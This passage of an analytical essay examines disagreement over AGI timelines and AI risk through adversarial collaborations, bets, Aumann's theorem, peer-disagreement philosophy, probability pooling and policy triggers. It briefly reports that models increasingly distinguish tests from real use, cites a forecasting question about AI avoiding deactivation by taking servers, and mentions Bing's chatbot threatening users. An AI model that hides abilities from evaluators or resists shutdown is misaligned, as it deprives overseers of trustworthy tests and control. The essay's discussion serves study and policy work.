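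One pair is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to disasters that allow no second try. Four more of their disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how fast AI will progress, which is close to the question of timelines.

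Across thousands of such pairs on existential risk, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. If that is right, evidence should influence this debate more than it would a moral dispute. Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration suggested the same thing but took far more resources. They intend their map more for onlookers than for the opponents.

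The map doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show how much anyone would change their view if a premise turned out to be false. The guests weren't answering each other, and for 76% of conclusions the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left out. The five categories also don't cover standards of evidence. If one person distrusts any long theoretical argument and another trusts a particular one, they would appear to disagree about causes, although facts about causes might not resolve their disagreement.

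### Statements that opponents sign together

In 2025 the *AI 2027* team held several public debates with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's theses, starting with the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. In November 2025 the two sides then published a list of points they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds AGI, and that AGI built and deployed soon would not be a normal technology.

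That narrows the dispute to whether and when AGI will come, and what would slow it down. Kapoor and his co-authors also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that it may still fail at routine tasks in 2029, and that nobody has worked out how to make it reliably do what people intend. They want developers to be open about their systems, independent auditors to check those systems, and governments to watch for AI that improves itself in secret.

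Agreeing that something "may" happen commits signatories to little, because one can mean 10% and another 90%. The policy points commit them to more, since each side supports measures that its own forecast alone might not lead it to stress. Neither side had to change its forecast to agree on any of this. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

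### Bets

A bet forces both sides to agree on wording and costs the loser something. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for AI, including making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

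At those odds, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought he had more than a 91% chance of winning, so the bet shows that he was very confident. It shows much less about Marcus, who should have accepted even if he thought Brundage was 90% likely to win. A bet shows only that two people's estimates are on opposite sides of a probability threshold. This one also needs judges to decide what deserves a Pulitzer, and the two sides could disagree about that as easily as about AGI.

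Bets on transformative events have a further problem, because the winner may be unable to collect or may no longer need the money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is therefore also a loan, with interest of 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 7% above inflation should take Yudkowsky's side even if certain that the world will survive. Someone who can borrow at 2% above inflation should take it only if they think the chance of doom is above 35%. Anyone who expects AGI to make everybody rich also has reason to want the money first, and an opponent then has to trust them to repay it years later.

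### Why the two groups did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed more in outlook than in their views about AI. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. They multiplied the probabilities of the many things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and got a low probability of extinction. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and calculated a low probability that everything needed for humanity to survive would go right. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if safety researchers changed their minds.

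The exercises may instead have been poor tests. Each side had only eleven people, and redrawing the samples at random changed the ranking of most questions. The organisers picked sceptics who had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded. They paid participants by the hour, and nobody can reward accurate forecasts about 2100 in time for the reward to matter. Some wording was also vague. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding deactivation" meant renting spare servers or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

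The second project corrected several faults of the first by giving people more time, better-informed opponents and moderators. They still barely changed their views, which counts against the idea that they only needed a longer conversation. But their failure to converge within eight weeks is weak evidence of a clash of worldviews. Nadia and Oskar, for example, have an excellent crux, and neither has any reason to change their view until they learn the answer.

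The weakness of the cruxes is better evidence, because it suggests that the disagreement will also persist after the crux questions are answered. But this assumes that people know how they would react to events, and they may not. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Then the political mood changed during the project, and one of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Another question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour on almost the same question, the median answer was 17%, which was lower than the estimate if the disasters never happened.

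Nobody estimated the combined effect of several answers either. If ten independent questions were answered and each answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. The real questions overlap, so the total is probably lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

Part of the difficulty comes from asking about extinction. Someone who puts its probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no question about the next few years can be expected to change it much. Disagreements about AGI dates are easier to work on. Oskar's 20% could rise or fall a lot, and his crux with Nadia resolves in two years. People have also changed their dates substantially in response to evidence, as Erdil did between 2023 and 2026. Differences of outlook probably explain much of the dispute about extinction, but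 the two projects are a poor guide to how hard the dispute about timelines will be to resolve.

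## What to believe when equally informed people disagree

Kokotajlo and Erdil both have expertise, have heard each other's arguments and know each other's figures. Philosophers have long argued about whether a disagreement like theirs should change what either person believes. Some think a person should move about halfway towards the view of an equally able opponent, while others think it depends on who has assessed the evidence better. A bystander with no view has the related problem of how to combine other people's probabilities into one.

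### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior cannot hold different credences in a claim once those credences are common knowledge. This means that both know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have entirely different evidence and never show it to each other.

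Suppose Pia and Quentin have a bent coin and consider every degree of bias equally likely. Pia tosses it once and gets heads, so by Laplace's rule she gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Quentin tosses it once, gets tails and says 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed it once, each can work out the other's result from their figure, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other tossed it, Quentin can't tell whether Pia's 2/3 came from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They might have to exchange figures several times, but they would end up agreeing.

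Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Pia and Quentin estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Pia learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Quentin learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Pia says 50% and Quentin says 33%. Quentin learns nothing from Pia's figure, because she would have said 50% with a high card too. Pia can infer from Quentin's figure that the card isn't the 4, but she already knew that, so she says 50% again. If the card had been high, she would have concluded that it was the 3 and dropped to zero. Quentin can therefore infer from her second answer that the card is low, and he moves to 50%.

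To prove this, suppose the figures are common knowledge. Then there is a set of possible situations that contains the true one, and in every situation in the set, Pia's evidence would lead her to her figure and Quentin's would lead him to his. Each figure must therefore be the right credence for someone who knew only that the truth lay in the set. Since Pia and Quentin share a prior, there is only one right credence for such a person, so their figures must be equal.

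### Which conditions fail for AGI

Private data alone can't explain a lasting disagreement between people who meet Aumann's conditions. An outsider who shared an AI company employee's prior, and was sure the employee was honest and reasoned well, could adopt the employee's credence in a research speed-up without seeing the company's figures. Outsiders and employees keep disagreeing because the outsiders doubt the employees' honesty or reasoning.

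Many people in the AGI dispute don't know each other's credences. Most of the researchers AI Impacts asked had little idea how far their views were from their colleagues', and people who define AGI differently give credences in different claims. But Kokotajlo and Erdil gave each other figures for the same event over the same three years, so they come close to knowing each other's credences.

Assuming a common prior is a more serious problem. Davidson considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 a reasonable estimate of the chance of success in the first year of AI research, and people who start at opposite ends of that range can disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other may also disagree because each suspects the other of a systematic bias in handling evidence. Both explanations are plausible here, since LeCun's prior comes from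 AI's history of setbacks, and Lifland once suspected that the field of AI safety attracted people with short timelines.

### Whether lasting disagreement is dishonest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that most lasting disagreements are dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break standards of reasoning that they expect others to follow, even if nobody lies.

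Cowen and Hanson begin with later research showing that Aumann's result holds under weaker versions of most of his assumptions. For example, if two people are only nearly certain that they have understood each other, their credences can still differ only slightly. The exception is the assumption of a common prior, so people who knowingly disagree must have different priors. Cowen and Hanson think the difference is usually that each person starts out believing they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson call this kind of self-flattery dishonest because people readily criticise it in others.

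Cowen and Hanson also describe a test. If two people with a common prior take each other's opinions fully into account, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own last one. Kokotajlo and Erdil would fail, because anyone could predict that Kokotajlo's next date will be earlier than the one Erdil has just named. Almost nobody seems to pass. Cowen and Hanson calculate that if one academic in ten thousand met their standard, and two million academics had a thousand long conversations each, about ten pairs should have stopped disagreeing, but they know of no such pair.

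The argument is weak where it infers self-flattering priors from different ones. Someone who starts with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year and someone who starts with 1/50 may simply have chosen different reference classes, and neither has to think the other reasons badly. Cowen and Hanson partly answer this by asking where a prior came from. A researcher who would have held the opposite prior had they joined the field ten years earlier has little reason to favour their current one. This gives both sides good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't settle what they should believe instead. Cowen and Hanson admit that a middle position can be defined in many ways and that people can disagree about those too.

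### Splitting the difference

Aumann's theorem is about ideal reasoners. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher David Christensen (2007) asks what fallible people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. In his example, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is more tired or has drunk more. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Philosophers call this position conciliationism.

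His main argument is that before doing the sum, both friends would have agreed that if they got different answers, each was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew that they would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now is not new evidence. The argument doesn't depend on the sum being simple. Christensen reaches the same conclusion about two weather forecasters with equal records who study the same data, when one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%.

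Being very confident doesn't exempt a person either. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and it wins if the three numbers printed on it add up to the winning number. Someone adds them up, gets a different number and is more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. Then the friend adds them up and announces a win. Unless the friend is joking, one of them added wrong, and it could easily be either person.

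In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) quotes an argument by Adam Elga, another conciliationist. Suppose a person could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed with a peer. After a hundred disagreements, they could conclude that they had been right about seventy times and were therefore the better judge, without checking any of the answers. Elga considers this absurd.

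### Letting the evidence count

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose Rosa and Sam study the same material, which supports a credence of 20% in some claim. Rosa reads it correctly and says 20%, while Sam misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the same two starting credences would lead to 50% whatever the material showed.

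The problem is worse when both peers are wrong in the same direction. If the evidence supports 30% and they say 70% and 90%, they would settle on 80%, which would count as reasonable only because two people who misread the evidence had met. A conciliationist could answer that splitting the difference deals with the disagreement but doesn't excuse the original mistakes. Kelly replies that Rosa and Sam would then both hold a credence of 50% on the same total evidence, yet only Rosa's would be reasonable.

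Kelly thinks people should instead respond to everything they know, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Rosa should therefore move towards Sam, but not as far as Sam should move towards her. Kelly also rejects the view that someone who has read the evidence correctly can ignore a peer. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom tells her it contains an error. Although the proof is valid, she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it.

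This also gives Kelly an answer to Elga. He agrees that nobody should adopt a general policy of being 70% confident whenever a peer disagrees. He thinks the right level of confidence depends on the evidence in each case, and that the evidence will sometimes favour the peer.

Conciliationists have another problem when the disagreement is about conciliationism itself. Suppose a philosopher is 90% sure that people should split the difference, and a peer is 10% sure. If she follows her own rule, she drops to 50% and is no longer convinced of it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes conciliationism as a rule for every subject, and recommends moving toward a peer's view on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends the general approach by arguing that if evidence of one's own mistakes should affect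 one's beliefs about the world at all, conciliationism probably follows.

### Using one's own argument against the other person

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen traces the split between the two camps to how people should judge an opponent's reliability. He thinks they should do so without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question, a principle called independence. *From Independence to Conciliationism* explains that the principle is meant to rule out the argument "she disagrees with me, but I'm right, so she's wrong and I can ignore her".

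Independence still allows people to dismiss some opinions. Suppose the friend at the restaurant had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks one could ignore that answer, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. This judgment is about the kind of reasoning each person used, so it doesn't assume that $43 is right. Kelly reaches the same conclusion more directly, because the size of the bill is overwhelming evidence against $450, no matter who believes it.

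Everyone at the table can check the $450 answer against the total on the bill, but nobody has an equally reliable check on a date for AGI. People in the AGI dispute sometimes treat an opponent's date as if they had one. Under independence, Kokotajlo can't discount Erdil's forecast on the grounds that Erdil doubts the software-only singularity, since that is the main thing they disagree about. He can discount it if Erdil has a worse record on resolved questions or hasn't read the relevant research.

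Kelly thinks independence is too strict. A person who sees what the evidence supports usually has some justification for thinking that they have seen it, while someone who has misread it lacks that justification, even though the two cases may feel similar. He may be right, but his view is hard to act on, because the person who has misread the evidence will also claim to have read it correctly. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) takes a position between Kelly's and Christensen's, giving counterexamples to Christensen's principle and then defending a revised version.

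### Two researchers, a builder and a bystander

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but in January 2026 their median dates for AGI were four years apart. If they are peers, conciliationists would have them meet halfway, at about the start of 2033. Kelly would have whoever interpreted the evidence better move less. In practice, his advice here is probably close to the conciliationists', because both forecasters rely on several ambiguous clues, which are much weaker evidence to set against a colleague's doubts than a mathematician's valid proof. If both forecasters satisfied Aumann's conditions, they would already agree, so either their priors differ or at least one suspects the other of bias.

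The builder of a design has tacit knowledge of it that an outside critic lacks, but also has more reason to want it to work. A conciliationist would have each of them weigh both facts without first deciding whether the design is any good. By that standard, a builder can't dismiss critics for lacking the right theory of intelligence, as Pei Wang came close to doing, because that theory is part of the dispute. Kelly would let the builder stay more confident than the critic if what the builder has learned really supports the design. The critic can't see that evidence and has only the builder's confidence to go on, which is weak evidence, so on Kelly's view both could be reasonable and still disagree.

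The bystander's case, which Goertzel's admission about his own design also raised, is the simplest in one respect, because someone with no view has no reasoning of their own for independence to make them set aside. Kelly agrees with the conciliationists here. He thinks that if a person knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%, 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer. But a bystander who then studies the evidence forms a view, and has to decide how much weight to give it against the views of people who have studied the subject for years.

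### Whether anyone in the dispute is a peer

Hardly any two people who disagree about AGI are peers in the strict sense, with the same evidence and equal ability. *Disagreement* (2012), subtitled "a good peer is hard to find", examines the argument that people should give up many of their beliefs because peers disagree with them. If people rarely meet a peer, that argument gives them little reason to do so.

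Under a looser, more useful definition, Tara can count Umar as a peer if, setting aside the disputed question, she would expect him to be right as often as she is when they disagree. But disagreements about AGI come in clusters. Suppose Tara expects AGI by 2035 and Umar doesn't. They also disagree about whether language models understand what they write, whether skill at mathematics carries over to other work, and whether an economy can grow by 15% in a year. If Tara sets aside only the date, she will judge Umar by his answers to the other questions, conclude that he is usually wrong about AI, and barely change her view. Umar will judge her the same way. If each defers only to people who agree with them on related questions, the two camps will never get closer.

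Tara could instead set aside the whole cluster, but then she has little left to judge Umar by, because his skill at chess or tax law doesn't show how well he predicts AI. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen on this point and argues that nobody can judge impartially who is a peer.

That seems too pessimistic in the case of AGI, because short-term forecasts test people on questions outside the cluster, or at least at its edge. People who expect AGI sooner and people who expect it later did about equally well at predicting test scores for 2025. This gives each group a reason to treat the other as peers that doesn't depend on who is right about AGI. That reason is weak, because Umar could accept that Tara predicts test scores as well as he does and still think she misunderstands what they imply.

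In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985) thought that some disagreements, "by their very nature, are not subject to rational resolution" (quoted in *Deep Disagreement Reexamined*). These are clashes between the basic commitments that people rely on to judge any evidence. In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin's argument. On the first, the basic commitments themselves make rational argument impossible. On the second, the two sides have too little common ground to argue from. Henderson notes that Richard Feldman's reply to Fogelin addresses the first reading.

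The dispute about timelines doesn't look deep on either reading. Erdil's median has moved 23 years earlier since 2023, which would be strange if he and Kokotajlo had no common standards. The dispute about extinction is closer to a deep one, because the sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments, and another theoretical argument is unlikely to change that. But both sides accepted that some events would change their estimates, so they shared more than people do in a deep disagreement as Fogelin describes it.

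### Two ways to combine probabilities

A bystander who trusts two people equally still needs a way to turn their probabilities into one, which is known as pooling. The obvious method is to average them, so that 15% and 55% become 35%. Another is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, the square root of the product:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

A probability of 15% is odds of 0.18, and 55% is odds of 1.22. The product of these odds is about 0.22, and its square root is 0.46, which is a probability of 32%. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but not when one of the probabilities is tiny.

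| Two opinions | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 55% | 35% | 32% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.0012% | 10% | 0.17% |

The middle row uses the final median estimates of catastrophe from the concerned and sceptical groups in the eight-week collaboration. The average comes almost entirely from the higher figure, so it hardly changes if the sceptical estimate falls a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%. The geometric mean falls to a tenth of its previous value, because it depends on ratios, and in those terms the drop is as large as one from 10% to about 0.1%.

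The average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two people has the correct picture but can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, which averages to about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both people are trying to read the same evidence and each reads it somewhat too strongly or too weakly, because strength of evidence is a ratio. The concerned and the sceptics seem to have differed more in outlook than in random error, so the average probably suits them better. But a bystander who adopts 10% should expect to move to 20% or 0.12% on learning which outlook is right.

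Each method also has a technical flaw. Averaging probabilities gives different answers depending on whether new evidence is taken into account before or after averaging. Suppose two people say 15% and 55%, and then new evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they update first, they reach 26% and 71%, which average 48.5%. If the bystander averages first and then updates, the answer is 51.9%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 48.2% in either order.

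Taking the geometric mean of the odds can give inconsistent results for timelines. Suppose one person gives AGI a 15% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2050, and another gives 55% and 80%. Pooling their odds for each date gives 32% and 67%, which leaves 35% for the years between. But the two people individually give those years 35% and 25%, and pooling those odds gives 30%. Averaging the probabilities gives 30% both ways, so it is the safer choice for combining whole timelines.

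### When the pooled figure should be more extreme

Both methods always give an answer between the two opinions, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. If Pia and Quentin each toss the bent coin once and get heads, each will be 67% confident that the next toss will be heads. Any average of their figures is also 67%, but the two heads together should make them 75% confident, because each person's figure reflects only half of the evidence.

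Forecasters sometimes push a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. This is justified when the people whose estimates are pooled have different evidence, and the push should be larger the less their evidence overlaps. If they all have the same evidence, pooling their estimates adds no new evidence, so there is no reason to push.

The direction of the push depends on where people started. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the result away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, the 32% from the first row of the table becomes 24%. But suppose both people started from a prior of 5%, and entirely separate evidence took one to 15% and the other to 55%. Their evidence has likelihood ratios of about 3.4 and 23, both in favour of AGI. Multiplying the prior odds by both gives

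0.053 × 3.4 × 23 ≈ 4.1

which is a probability of about 80%. Extremizing would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, because 32% is below 50% but far above where both people began. With AGI, people rarely agree on a prior and usually share much of their evidence, so a bystander has little basis for choosing how far to push, or which way.

### Opinions with a common source

Any average of opinions is weaker evidence when the opinions share a source. As Kelly puts it, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. If students hold a view because their teacher did, counting them adds nothing to the teacher's opinion.

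Suppose nine forecasters read the same report and all say 55%, while a tenth, who works from other evidence, says 15%. The average of the ten forecasts is 51%. But if the nine were only repeating what the report implied, there are really two independent opinions, and their average is 35%. The forecasts that people changed after METR's study of Anthropic raise the same problem.

Averaging forecasts can help much less when the forecasters' errors partly come from a shared source. If that source accounts for half of the variance in each forecaster's error, averaging a hundred of them is only about as accurate as averaging two independent forecasters. Adding more people averages out their individual errors but not the shared one. A bystander may therefore learn more from one competent person who uses different evidence than from another fifty who follow the same few companies. Better track records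 can justify giving some people more weight, but they don't correct for this, because people who share a source can all have done well for the same reason.

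## Deciding before the disagreement is settled

A government that has to decide in 2027 whether to prepare for AGI can't wait for Kokotajlo and Erdil to agree. Their disagreement may not affect its decision, because some precautions are worth taking under both forecasts and others aren't worth taking under either.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A decision involves risk when people know the probabilities, as they do with dice. It involves ambiguity when they can defend a range of probabilities for the same event. The chance of a software-only singularity is ambiguous because Erdil puts it at 10–20%, Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%, and nobody can show that either estimate is unreasonable.

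Under deep uncertainty, people don't even agree on a model of how an event would come about. Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI depends on how fast AI automates AI research, while LeCun thinks AGI needs a kind of system that nobody has yet made work, so a more precise estimate from Kokotajlo's model would be little use to LeCun.

Under risk, a decision-maker can calculate the average result of each option and choose the best. Under ambiguity, they can repeat the calculation at both ends of the range and see whether the best option changes. Under deep uncertainty, the calculation may leave out the possibility that matters most.

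### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a government can spend $20 billion now on precautions, such as trained inspectors and secure computing centres. If AGI arrives within three years, it will cause $100 billion of damage without the precautions and $40 billion with them. If AGI arrives later, the government will have time to prepare, so spending now gains nothing.

| | AGI within three years | AGI later | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 55% |
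|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | $60bn | $20bn | $26bn | $42bn |
| Wait | $100bn | $0 | $15bn | $55bn |

The last two columns show the average cost if the chance of early arrival is 15% (the middle of Erdil's range) or 55% (to represent Kokotajlo's view). Someone who believes the chance is 15% should wait, and someone who believes it is 55% should spend.

The precautions are worth buying if the chance of early arrival is greater than their cost divided by the damage they prevent. Here that threshold is $20 billion divided by $60 billion, or 33%, which lies between the two forecasts. Both people should buy the precautions if they cost less than $9 billion, and neither should if they cost more than $33 billion.

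A government that trusts both people equally could combine their credences. Averaging them gives 35%, which is just high enough to justify spending, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 32%, which is just too low. The choice of formula changes the decision but makes little difference to the expected cost. At 35%, the expected cost is $34 billion for spending and $35 billion for waiting.

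People may find it as hard to agree on the damage as on the date. Someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone might put the damage a thousand times higher, and then even a tiny chance of early arrival would justify the spending. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution. They add that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

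### Options that do acceptably on every forecast

A robust option does acceptably well under every reasonable forecast, even if it is the best option under none of them. Suppose the government could train the inspectors alone for $6 billion, which would reduce the damage from early AGI to $70 billion. The expected cost would be $16.5 billion if the chance of early AGI is 15% and $44.5 billion if it is 55%. Neither forecaster would choose this, but it is at most $2.5 billion worse than their preferred option. Waiting could be as much as $13 billion worse, and the full package $11 billion worse.

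Whether a choice is robust depends on which forecasts the decision-maker considers credible. For someone who gives early arrival a 90% chance, training only the inspectors is $13 billion worse than buying the full package.

Sarma and colleagues focus much of their advice on steps that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and whichever design gets there. They want governments to hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track trends and set up forums for international coordination. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how a policy would change the outcome, since knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening isn't enough to decide what to do about it.

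Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect, many of the robust investments they recommend won't be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan sets out in advance which observations will lead to which actions. Suppose the government holds back the $20 billion but will spend it as soon as a particular warning sign appears. Suppose also that the sign has an 80% chance of appearing in time if AGI is going to arrive early, and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm if it isn't. The table compares this plan with the other options.

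| | AGI within three years | AGI later | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $100bn | $0 | $15bn | $55bn |
| Full package now | $60bn | $20bn | $26bn | $42bn |
| Inspectors only | $76bn | $6bn | $16.5bn | $44.5bn |
| Full package if the sign appears | $68bn | $2bn | $11.9bn | $38.3bn |

The plan with a trigger is cheapest on both forecasts, so the two people could adopt it without settling their disagreement. But it is cheapest only if the sign appears early enough. If the sign appeared so late that the $20 billion could prevent only $20 billion of damage, acting on it would save nothing overall, and the false alarms would make the plan slightly more expensive than waiting.

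The warning may well come late, because rival views tend to predict much the same events in the near term. Kapoor and colleagues report that people from both sides of the *AI 2027* debate spent two days at a July 2025 workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

AI companies already use triggers in "if-then commitments", which are promises to apply particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. An article in Transformer recommends these commitments because they let people skip arguing about whether and when an ability will arrive. People can still disagree about whether it has arrived, as they do about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for faster AI progress.

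The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would trigger security measures before a model's release, based on what it can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments need to pass the laws and set aside the money years earlier.

### Whether RAND's triggers have been met

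Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make planners reconsider their assumptions about long timelines. The first is AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are shorter than the trigger requires, but Sarma and colleagues don't specify how often the AI must succeed. If one success is enough, AI may well have met this trigger already, because an AI that fails most short research tasks might still finish a long project if a program can check each step.

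The second trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on the measure used. OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person works in its research organisation, so agents do 76% of the hours. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that this counts running time rather than discoveries or successful experiments. The other figures in the table are OpenAI's estimates for October, from *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026).

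| Measure of automation at OpenAI | Share |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by agents | 76% |
| 2–4 hour tasks that agents completed without help | 46% |
| 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed without help | 35% |
| Success at monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Success at writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The figure for 2–4 hour tasks was 23% in March, so at that pace it will pass 50% around the end of the year. Even then, half of AI research might not be automated, because people still set OpenAI's priorities and decide which results to pursue.

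Performance on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath has changed more clearly, though Sarma and colleagues set no threshold for this indicator. In early 2026 they wrote that leading models were well below expert level on both tests, and that progress on them would bear on whether current designs can truly reason. AI has since solved nearly all the problems in both.

Sarma and colleagues don't want a trigger to set off an automatic response. They note that policy didn't change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But a government that only promises to reconsider can keep delaying. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign-policy experts, published in July 2026, more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and only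 5% expected regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition warned that if AI improved suddenly, it might be too late to reduce the harm.

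Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, either. According to the 2026 edition, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. The 2025 edition mentions the option of requiring developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Under that rule, a lack of evidence would delay the release rather than the safeguards.

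*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want stronger evidence before governments adopt new AI rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already gives people the same dangerous information, restricting AI would have drawbacks and protect nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of AGI risk are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

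Casper and colleagues answer that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence underrepresents some dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Past safety can also mislead. The shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth. After those nine successes, Laplace's rule would still have given the next launch a 1 in 11 chance of failure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

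The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to look at who is asking for more evidence. But a company that would lose money from regulation has a motive to ask for more evidence whether or not the danger is real, so its request is weak evidence about the danger. The comparison is also limited because researchers could study people who had smoked for decades, while nobody can yet study the effects of AGI.

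Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but it is also a reason to introduce reporting rules now, because the reports would supply some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering large models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks.

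The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors that calls for evidence-based policy, but that article sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". They still disagree, in part, about how small the drawbacks of reporting rules are. Casper and colleagues admit that the reports could lead to stricter rules later, but think this would happen only if the information in them persuaded lawmakers.

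### What both camps support

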